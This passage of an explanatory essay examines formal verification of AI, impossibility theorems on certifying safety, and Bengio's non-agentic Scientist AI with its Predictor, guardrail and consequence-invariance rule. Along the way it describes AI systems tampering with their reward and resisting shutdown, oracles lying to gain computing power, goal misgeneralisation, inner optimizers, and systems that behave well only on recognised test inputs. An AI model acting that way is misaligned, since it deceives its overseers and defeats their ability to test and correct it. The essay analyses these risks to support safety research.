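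Current verifiers start by computing quick bounds and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025. Its developers say it can handle networks with millions of parameters if they are convolutional, the kind used for images. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, at least ten thousand times as many.

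The properties that can be proved today are also modest. A typical one is robustness, for example that changing each pixel of a particular photograph by up to 1 per cent cannot make the network misclassify a stop sign. The proof covers only that photograph and slightly altered versions of it, so each new photograph needs its own proof. Nobody has a comparable formula for "never helps anyone build a weapon", so even a verifier that could handle a frontier model's size could not check for it.

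Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, may be even harder to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a recent proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which in the worst case is far harder than an NP-complete problem.

Guaranteed safe designs can avoid much of this difficulty. In the water tank example, the proof covered the gate and the pump, so the AI could have been a network of any size. A proof about the network itself becomes necessary when there is no simple backup. ARIA hopes to make such proofs manageable by training a second network to serve as the certificate, but someone still has to verify that this second network is a valid certificate in every state of the system.

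### AI that writes the proofs

Proofs are starting to take less human effort because AI can now do much of the writing. Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) by giving language models formal specifications and asking for programs with proofs that a checker would accept. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

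| Language | Share of specifications met |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The gap between the languages is partly because Dafny finds many steps of a proof automatically, while Lean usually requires more of them to be written out. In an older set of Dafny problems, the model is given the program and only has to supply the missing hints for the checker. The best success rate on these problems rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. These figures predate the models of 2026, so current success rates are probably higher.

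Most benchmark problems are short functions. A project from early 2026 is closer to real software. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude translate the compression library zlib into Lean, and Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This is a good property to prove because it takes one line to state and covers most of what users want from a compression library.

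Formal proof in mathematics has advanced at least as fast. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, though some took up to three days. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its system Gauss, working from an outline by human mathematicians, had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks. The proof is about 25,000 lines of Lean, an eighth of the length of the seL4 proof. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 also include proofs in Lean. Readers can trust those theorems without trusting OpenAI or its model, provided each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim in words, but manuscripts without a Lean proof still need referees.

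If AI cut the work of the seL4 proof a hundredfold, the proof would take about six person-weeks instead of 12 person-years. That would be a great gain for software, but it would help less with an AI that runs an electricity grid, where the proof is only one part of the work.

### What faster proving leaves undone

Producing proofs faster would not have corrected the engineers' estimate of the disturbance in the water tank. The ARIA thesis acknowledges this limit and predicts that, as proofs get easier to produce, more of the trust will rest on "the specs and surrounding assumptions".

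AI can help to write specifications, but a proof checker is less useful there, because people have to judge whether a specification captures what they meant. Even AlphaProof started from problems that human experts had translated into Lean. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark by Zhe Ye, Zhengxu Yan and colleagues, scored code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61 per cent of them and a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for 51 per cent, but it found a proof for under 4 per cent. Although proof was by far the weakest of the three, it is also the part where AI can train on results that the checker accepts.

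Work on world models is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) explains that methods for building a provably correct controller need an explicit, finite model of the environment and an exhaustive search of its states, which makes them impractical in open-ended settings. Newer methods build verification into neural network training, but they assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, assume known equations for how the system moves, or don't scale.

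Delgrange proposes that the AI keep learning its world model and track how reliable each part is. A warehouse robot trained in the main corridor might discover a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has seldom been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that accounted for the limits of the training data could withhold certification of the route. For a new environment, a language model would write a world model as a program, and a verifier would check it for inconsistencies and send it back for revision. A consistent program that omitted the forklifts could still pass. Delgrange presents this as a vision for research, and the conference published it in a track for "blue sky" ideas.

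A model can also predict well on average and still be dangerous to plan with. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is right about 999 routes but wrongly predicts that the thousandth, which leads off a cliff, is the fastest. A planner that compares all thousand to find the fastest will choose that route. The more plans an AI can compare, the more likely it is to choose one because of a mistake like this, so a world model that is good enough for a weak AI may not be good enough for a strong one.

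### Proof and the physical world

Andrew Dickson makes the case against relying on proof in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He expects proofs about physical systems to cover rough approximations at best, and only over short periods, because only measurement can show whether a world model is right. For the harms that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, the model would have to describe human biology in far more detail than anyone can manage. Someone would also have to measure the starting conditions and keep inspecting the real equipment to confirm that it still matched the proof's description.

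Designers can sometimes avoid having to model something complicated by forbidding more. A machine that makes DNA to order could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. The proof would then only have to cover comparing a sequence with the list, and would need no biology. But experts would have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine couldn't make new sequences, which are often what a laboratory wants it for.

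This reply works best in environments that people built. It works very well for computers, reasonably well for electricity grids, and hardly at all for the human body. ARIA's choices fit this pattern, as its programme now starts with cybersecurity and ARIA hopes to move on to physical systems later. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, the programme's thesis suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong, so this suggestion concedes much of Dickson's point.

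The limited reach of today's proofs makes guaranteed safe AI a weaker reason for a halt. The case for stopping AI development depends mostly on what a superintelligence might do through biology, persuasion or the economy, and those are the areas where researchers are furthest from having a trustworthy world model.

### Who says what counts as harm?

A specification needs a definition of harm, and Großmann doubts that anyone can settle on one. People disagree about what they value, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what they want. Knowledge also changes. An AI might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen turned out to rely on a closely related binding, the same help could be useful to someone making a weapon. The specification's writers couldn't have mentioned a pathogen they had never heard of.

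AI may also change the standard people judge it by. If millions of people spend their days with AI agents, they may come to accept behavior from them that they would reject now. Systems that each meet their own specification can also do damage together, just as companies that each follow the law can ruin a river with their combined pollution.

One answer is to agree on a fair procedure for choosing the rules, rather than on the values behind them. ARIA has funded work toward this, studying how groups can deliberate and bargain over acceptable risks. Großmann finds this approach more plausible than searching for the one right set of values, but replies that people would then disagree about which procedure is fair.

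Regulators set numerical limits on radiation, people argue about them, and regulators revise them as the evidence changes. A safety specification could work the same way if it covered a narrow enough system. But for an AI that can do almost anything, the list of limits would have no obvious end.

Großmann's argument counts more against an exit condition that someone checks only once. He singles out MIRI for wanting development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved", as if that happened on a particular day. Ending a halt at the first accepted proof would be the same mistake, because the specification behind the proof would go out of date. Someone would need the authority to revise the specification and to withdraw any system that no longer met it.

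### The impossibility theorems

Several papers from 2026 claim to prove that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. Most of them build on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have tried to prove that conjecture since 1742 without success, so no one can currently certify the program.

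The theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads a program before it runs and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If programs can express any computation and may run for ever, and the rules are about visible behaviour, no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. If the programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can always be right, but checking some programs will then take about as long as running them.

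The result doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that may turn away safe programs, as Pérez-Acle also proves. Such a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Linux already works this way when it loads certain extensions into its kernel, accepting only those that its verifier can prove safe. ARIA's gate would reject the Goldbach program, and a better one would be needed. What a gatekeeper can confirm also depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule is "publish a signed statement before acting", a short record can show that a program has kept it, so a gatekeeper could in time approve every program that complies. It still couldn't identify every program that breaks the rule, since one that has done nothing so far may yet publish. If the rule is "never perform the forbidden action", a gatekeeper could in time identify every violation,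 but not every program that complies.

The practical value of a cautious gatekeeper depends on how much it rejects. Pérez-Acle tried all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never cleared an unsafe program certified 98.2 per cent of them. A cruder rule did worse on a different set of tiny machines, accepting 72 per cent of the safe ones with three internal states and only 47 per cent of those with five. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that either figure carries over to real AI agents, whose programs are far longer and may come from a system trying to get past the gatekeeper.

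Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, proves that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, complete if it never rejects a safe one, and tractable if it finishes in reasonable time. The proof assumes that the system must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs, and that it belongs to a class of networks flexible enough to compute almost anything.

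Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever that number is larger than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 both output 1 every time, so the tester can't tell them apart. A sound tester has to reject both, and with these nine inputs it would reject every aligned system whose θ is above zero.

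This part of the argument covers only verifiers that learn about a system by running it, since anyone who could read θ would have the answer immediately. For verifiers that can look inside, Agarwal relies on the NP-completeness result for neural networks, which concerns the worst case, and on the assumption, shared by most computer scientists, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Agarwal also shows that any two of the three qualities are possible together, and gives α,β-CROWN as an example of a verifier that is sound and tractable. A guaranteed safe design also chooses soundness and tractability, and performs worse as a result.

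*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) represents each action of an AI, together with its circumstances and the policy it should follow, as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem states that if a fixed proof system never proves anything false, then for large enough n it can never prove that an action both complies with its policy and has a string of complexity greater than n.

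Suppose the system could prove, for some large number n, that a particular string has complexity greater than n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of this kind, and print that string. The program would need only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. The string's complexity would therefore be far below n, and the proven statement would be false.

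But the argument never uses the claim that the action complies. It would work just as well for the claim about complexity alone, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant action above a given complexity does not follow. Suppose the policy is that the first bit must be 0. Half of all strings comply, many of them as complex as a string can be, and a verifier can certify each one by reading a single bit. Hasan in any case recommends attaching a proof to each action, as ARIA's gatekeeper would require.

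The theorem closest to the fears behind a halt is about AI that rewrites itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines general AI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without limit. No procedure can always tell whether the next version of such a system will be safe, even if the current one is. A second AI supervising the first doesn't solve the problem, because any supervisor able to judge a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

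Another of the paper's theorems deals with verifiers that test a system on a finite set of inputs and approve it if its behaviour is correct on all of them. A system that could recognise those inputs could behave well on them and badly on all others, and could keep doing so through every new version. This is a serious warning about safety tests, but it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that reads the program and withholds approval until it has a proof. Gumbau Mezquita gives little credit to verifiers that turn down a system despite good evidence, since they either approve nothing or reject some safe systems. However, a gatekeeper that requires proof is expected from the start to reject some safe systems.

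The paper considers an AI that must prove each action safe before taking it, and stop for a new check whenever it has modified itself. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the AI would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long, and that the check comes with no general guarantee. However, if the gatekeeper found no proof, it could keep the old version running. An AI under this rule could improve only as fast as someone could prove its improvements safe, while rivals without the rule could improve without waiting for proofs.

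## How would a non-agentic scientist AI work?

A gatekeeper has to keep people safe whatever the AI behind it is trying to do. Yoshua Bengio's proposal addresses why an AI would try to do anything its makers never asked for. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) blame the same two practices that Bengio described to Wiblin, training models to imitate people and then rewarding them, for instance for answers that people approve of. They call the resulting goal-seeking "implicit agency" and warn that it may not show in anything the model writes.

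People write to sell, plead and win arguments. A model that can continue their sentences convincingly has learned what someone with those aims would write next, and it may begin to act on those aims itself.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when developers reward exactly the right thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only for doing so. The coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same reward.

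The paper extends this worry with an analogy to training a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown bear can take the fish by force. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. An AI that understood this could get more reward by overwriting the number than by doing its job, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. This argument describes the best possible policy for a system that maximises reward, and training may not find that policy. When the paper was written, researchers had seen only weak forms of such tampering, in situations they had set up to provoke it.

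### A scientist instead of an agent

Scientist AI, an alternative to agentic AI proposed in 2025, would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for the system. Scientists could ask it which theories fit their data and which experiment would best distinguish those theories. Companies could attach it to their agents as a guardrail. Researchers could use it to help design smarter AI, a job Bengio's group considers particularly dangerous to give to agents.

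The use of Scientist AI most directly relevant to a halt is helping to design AI. Scher and colleagues had doubts about letting AI do alignment research, partly because there was no AI assistant anyone could trust, and Scientist AI is an attempt to build one.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to get safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They made this case without equations in 2025, and the 2026 paper supplies the mathematics for one component, the Predictor.

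### "Someone claimed X"

Before training, software would rewrite every document as statements that are either true or false and label each one as an observation or a claim. Observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. Nearly everything else would count as a claim, and the software would record who made it, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record as true that the society stated this in 2025, but would leave open whether the Earth is accelerating.

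The label changes what a model learns from a sentence such as "I don't want to die". An ordinary model learns to produce the sentence in the right places. The Predictor would learn that a certain person wrote it on a certain day, and would have to explain why. The explanation might be that people fear death, which the Predictor can learn without learning to write as though it were afraid.

Nobody has finished the software that would do this. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but not the algorithm for doing it. Because their safety argument depends on labelled data, they would not start from an existing language model, though they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence. The full design would therefore need a model trained from scratch, even if it reused today's architectures and data.

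### What the Predictor learns

A question to the Predictor consists of a context x and a statement y. Its answer, Q(y | x), is a probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this answer towards the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the dataset of n labelled statements. P_0 is the prior, which gives every possible explanation of the world a probability before any data come in. The data then raise the probability of explanations that predicted them well and lower that of the others.

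Suppose a company announces that its new drug works, and the probability of this was 20 per cent beforehand. The company would make the announcement 95 per cent of the time if the drug worked, and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't. The posterior is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

The announcement is weak evidence, because the company would probably have made it anyway. An independent trial then reports success, which happens 80 per cent of the time with a drug that works and 10 per cent of the time with one that doesn't. The probability that the drug works rises to 76 per cent.

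The training loss, J(Q), is zero only if every answer equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest, in a narrow sense, if it aims at this target. Its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, not on what anyone might do after hearing them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if nobody recorded the evidence that mattered. It will also only approximate the posterior, since calculating it exactly would take far too long.

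The theory assumes that a correct description of the world is among the explanations the prior allows. The stated justification is that every known scientific theory can be written in words, mathematics or computer code.

### The Explainer

Most of the data would be claims and would seldom record directly whether something was true, so the Predictor might learn only to predict what people say. A second trained component, the Explainer, is meant to prevent this. For each question, it proposes hidden causes that could account for the data, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. Whenever the data contain "someone claimed X", the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible causes. Training then adjusts the probability of X according to how well X helps explain who said what.

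Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the main explanations for claims, because one fact can account for many claims. If a compound is toxic, that explains a laboratory report, a warning label and a complaint from a factory worker in another country. Without the fact, each would need its own explanation. This reasoning is persuasive for toxicity but weaker for a popular myth, because "they all heard the same story" also explains many claims at once. They treat their expectation as an assumption that researchers should test. One test would be to ask the Predictor about the same matter in both forms, "X is true" and "someone claimed X", and check that it distinguishes them.

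The system can also use the Explainer when answering people's questions. For example, a network's first estimate of whether a mathematical conjecture is true may be poor. The Explainer can propose several proof sketches, the Predictor can rate the steps, and the system can average the results. People can then read the sketches to see the reasoning behind the answer.

### Consequence invariance

A forecast can change the thing it is about. If a trusted AI announces that a bank is likely to fail, customers will withdraw their money, which will make the bank more likely to fail. If developers rewarded the AI whenever its forecasts came true, they would also reward it for starting bank runs.

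The 2026 design therefore requires consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards an answer for its effects. Developers fix the dataset before training begins. They may not score versions of the Predictor, or choose between them even after training, by the actual or expected effects of people using their answers. Developers may add observations of what happened to the dataset for a later training run, labelled like any others.

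The Predictor can still learn about effects under this rule. It has to answer questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if this forecast is published?", and training corrects those answers the same way it corrects all others.

The authors also define the idea formally, using shuffles. A shuffle, σ, swaps possible futures with one another and leaves the past and all prior probabilities as they were. Training is consequence-invariant if every shuffle satisfies

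ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) is the probability that one step of training turns the Predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t. If training favoured Predictors that led to one future over an equally likely one, swapping the two futures would change which Predictors it favoured, and the equation would fail.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker on a line moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's own forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of a quarter and three-quarters. To bring the marker to +5 from any starting point, a Predictor would have to forecast "right" whenever the marker was below +5 and "left" whenever it was above. The mirror image of this pattern would steer the marker to −5. A Predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike therefore can't steer the marker to either point, but it could still steer it to 0, which is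 its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they leave as an open question. The exact posterior treats equivalent futures alike, but a half-trained Predictor may treat them differently through ordinary error, which is why the requirement applies to training. An inspector would find it hard to check this requirement by questioning the finished system, and would have to examine how developers trained it.

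### What the system releases

People would use the Predictor through a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the Predictor and other tools and determines what to release. If the system needs goals, programmers would write them into this code, where others can read them. Bengio plans to build agents this way too, but the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover them.

The scaffold looks for an answer that stays correct after release. Suppose the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of q changes that chance to 0.1 + 0.8q. The only forecast that stays correct is 50 per cent, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. That forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would make the bank five times as likely to fail.

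The guardrail is there to catch such cases. The designers first have to define a harm, H. The scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system abstains. It compares the two as log-odds, with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

excess = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | abstain)

The system withholds the answer if the excess is at or above a threshold, α. For the bank, the excess is about 2.2, which means publishing multiplies the odds of failure by nine.

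This comparison assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Abstaining may not be cautious when an AI is advising an ambulance crew. Such an AI would need a safe fallback, much like the backup controller in ARIA's design.

### When theories disagree

The guardrail also has to work when the Predictor can't tell which theory is right. Suppose an agent in a laboratory wants to run an experiment. Theory A has a posterior weight of 0.9 and predicts harm with a probability of 0.1 per cent. Theory B has a weight of 0.1 and predicts harm with a probability of 40 per cent. The average is

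0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0409

or about 4.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from theory B. If the risk of abstaining is 0.1 per cent, the excess log-odds is

ln(0.0409 / 0.9591) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 3.75

so the experiment multiplies the odds of harm by about 43. A guardrail set to block any tenfold increase, which corresponds to an α of about 2.3, would stop it. The measure is relative, however. A rise from one in a million to one in 23,000 gives the same 3.75, so designers would need different thresholds for different harms.

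*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a more cautious rule. Suppose one of several theories is right, but nobody knows which. If every action whose risk exceeds a set limit under any of the theories is blocked, the true risk of the allowed actions can't exceed that limit.

A single implausible theory could then block every action, so the rule leaves such theories out. It ranks the theories by weight, heaviest first, and divides each theory's weight by the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. A theory counts as plausible if the result reaches a cut-off. For theory B the result is 0.1, so with any cut-off up to 0.1 the rule gives a risk of 40 per cent instead of 4.1 per cent.

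The two rules come apart as evidence against theory B builds up. With a cut-off of 0.01, they give these results:

| Weight of theory B | Average risk | Excess log-odds of the average | Risk by the worst plausible theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.75 | 40% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 2.20 | 40% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.10 | 0.1% |

The cautious rule guards against theory B only if the theory's weight is above the cut-off. If the weight is 2 per cent, the averaging guardrail would allow the experiment, while the cautious rule still gives a risk of 40 per cent. If it is 0.5 per cent, theory B falls below the cut-off and the cautious rule gives a lower risk than the average does.

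The cautious rule comes with a guarantee. If the cut-off is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list for as long as the system runs, and the rule never understates the risk. This holds because data that the true theory generates seldom count heavily against it. For example, the chance that its weight will ever fall below 5 per cent of its starting value is at most 5 per cent.

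How low the cut-off must be depends on the prior. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.2, a cut-off just under 0.01 gives 95 per cent confidence that it will pass. But Scientist AI's prior has to cover every possible explanation of the world, and the true one might start at one in a billion. The cut-off would then have to be below one in 20 billion. So many theories would pass that some would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

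Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simple game. An agent picks from ten slot machines, up to 25 times, and learns how they pay as it plays. A payout above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game, so an agent that chases high payouts tends to cause an explosion. Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the Bayesian calculation can be exact in this toy setting, which has only 1,024 possible theories of how the machines pay.

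The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games. With a very low cut-off, the cautious rule prevented most explosions but blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little. With a high cut-off, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At cut-offs in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than the plain average. Results from one kind of game aren't conclusive, but these don't suggest that the cautious rule allows more useful work at the same risk. The 2026 design uses the average and relies on developers to choose a conservative threshold.

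Either rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Those were exact in the game, but a real guardrail would get them from a trained network. Bengio and colleagues' open problems include the network's errors and the possibility that an agent learns to propose harmful actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Since training never quite reaches the posterior, it always stops at some imperfect Predictor, and that one might be dangerous. The 2026 paper defines "dangerous" by what would happen if people used the Predictor behind its guardrail. A Predictor is dangerous if, over its whole period of use, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that always abstains. The main theorem gives a bound that holds at every step t of training:

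ν_t(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at step t. For the right side, Bengio and colleagues sort all Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion in any band was dangerous before training, and training increased that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

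The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be larger. The theorem needs only a finite C_bad and a training process that never produces a kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. But the bound is useful only if C_bad and R_shell are both small, and the paper gives arguments for this, but no proof.

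They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

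0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. One false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. The share might then be closer to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a belief would clash with many related statements, so training would penalise it. That seems likely for beliefs that bear on a lot of evidence, and less likely for others.

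They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence invariance. Training gives no reward for bringing about H, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance if they were easier to reach from a random start. Nobody knows how large this accidental bias could be.

The wider safety case also assumes that the posterior is the loss's only minimum, that training includes enough questions about harm, and that nobody has rigged the prior or the dataset. The guardrail must also be good enough to keep a perfect Predictor within A_safe. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If each answer could add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, and the effects added up, 50 answers would add 5 and multiply the odds by almost 150.

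The paper also measures danger by the posterior, so it ignores hazards that the data don't reveal. The argument leaves out misuse and honest mistakes.

A weaker result does not depend on C_bad being small, or on R_shell. If training is accurate and the guardrail is adequate, then with enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior itself. This gives no assurance about the intermediate versions produced during training, which include any real Predictor.

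In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero tells the public that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is "extremely small" under conditions it states clearly. But nobody can currently calculate C_bad or R_shell. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much, because what matters is the share of dangerous networks among those that predict well, and almost no random networks do.

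Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search couldn't confirm the claim by finding none. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same weakness in testing ordinary AI.

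## Would it stay free of goals once it is put to use?

Long before Scientist AI, researchers studied "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and concluded that even these could be dangerous. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested that an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts might lie to people to get more computing power, or lead them to kill each other because a world without people would be easier to predict.

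Consequence-invariant training removes that reward. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a plan over many answers. However, the scaffold may supply earlier questions as context.

A company might find the rule against rewarding consequences hard to keep. Suppose it releases two versions of a Predictor, and customers prefer the one that flatters them. If the company drops the other version, it has selected a Predictor for its effect on people, even though the training code contains nothing about customers. An inspector would therefore have to look at business decisions as well as code.

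### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some questions have several answers that would each prove correct. Suppose a bank's depositors leave their money in if the published risk of failure is below 30 per cent, and the true risk is then 10 per cent. If the published risk is 30 per cent or higher, they withdraw their money, and the true risk rises to 90 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both be accurate, so whoever chooses which one to publish largely decides whether the bank survives.

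Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold makes this choice, not the Predictor. The Predictor is trained to treat a published forecast as imposed from outside, so the question becomes "if someone publishes 90 per cent, how likely is the bank to fail?", which has only one correct answer. The scaffold follows a written rule that auditors can read, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which deals with the same problem of multiple answers, also leaves the choice to the scaffold.

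This reply answers the worry about secret steering, but someone still has to write the rule. That is easy in the bank example. In an election where voters would elect whichever candidate the AI named as the likely winner, however, the rule would determine who won.

Other questions have no consistent answer. Suppose a bank has a 60 per cent risk of failing, but a regulator will rescue it if the published risk is 50 per cent or more, which would cut the true risk to 5 per cent. Every forecast is then wrong. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the forecast with the smallest error, which here is just under 50 per cent. That forecast is only about 10 points off, but it leaves the bank without a rescue. The guardrail would allow it because publishing nothing would leave the bank in the same danger. A forecast of 60 per cent would be far less accurate but would probably save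 the bank.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

A network might develop a goal even if training never rewards one. For example, a network that predicts a chess player's moves may have to learn something like planning, and it could then use that ability to pursue a goal of its own. Researchers use the term "inner optimizer" for a planner that forms inside a trained network.

Bengio and colleagues don't rule out an inner optimizer, but they argue that it would have to get many dangerous answers past the guardrail to cause serious harm. They argue that a Predictor with the pattern of errors needed for that should be rare, whatever causes the errors.

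Bengio and colleagues also expect the Explainer to expose hidden reasoning. What the network writes may differ from what it believes, and the problem of finding out what it believes is known as eliciting latent knowledge. When the Predictor answers through the Explainer, each step is a sentence with its own probability, and those probabilities determine the answer. A false conclusion therefore requires a false step, and training penalises steps that contradict the Predictor's other answers. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because the network may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

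*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, understates the remaining gap when it says that the system may withhold knowledge "but it won't lie". Bengio expects a Predictor that lacks knowledge to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would make the guardrail cautious. But when a harm is rare, a Predictor that lacks knowledge will usually give it a low probability. Someone who knows nothing about a white powder, for example, would put the chance that it is deadly at well under 1 per cent. A guardrail would therefore need a separate warning that the estimate is unreliable. Bengio says he has a method for training the network to give this warning, but he doesn't count it among the formal requirements.

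The posterior might also favour a theory in which a hidden schemer generated the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a Predictor that gave this theory substantial weight would also predict the schemer's harms, so the guardrail would block more. This seems right as long as the theory specifies what the schemer will do next.

### How rare is rare?

The safety theorem is useful only if dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training loss, and if training doesn't favour them. An appendix to the 2026 paper supports the first condition with geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question. Only m of these dimensions matter for a particular harm. If the direction is random, the share of the squared error that falls in the harmful dimensions averages m/d. The chance that this share reaches some higher level v is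 at most

exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))

Suppose d is 1,000,000 and m is 10,000, so the average share is 1 per cent, and a Predictor becomes dangerous at 2 per cent. D is then about 0.0039, and the chance of a dangerous Predictor is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. This protection comes from the number of dimensions. With only 100 dimensions, one of them harmful, the average share is still 1 per cent, but the bound is 82 per cent, which is no reassurance.

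A trained network may have far fewer independent dimensions than there are questions, because one belief affects many answers. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the harmful errors may lie in "flat" directions, along which the network can change a lot with little increase in loss. If that raised the average share to 2 per cent, a dangerous Predictor would be ordinary and the argument would fail.

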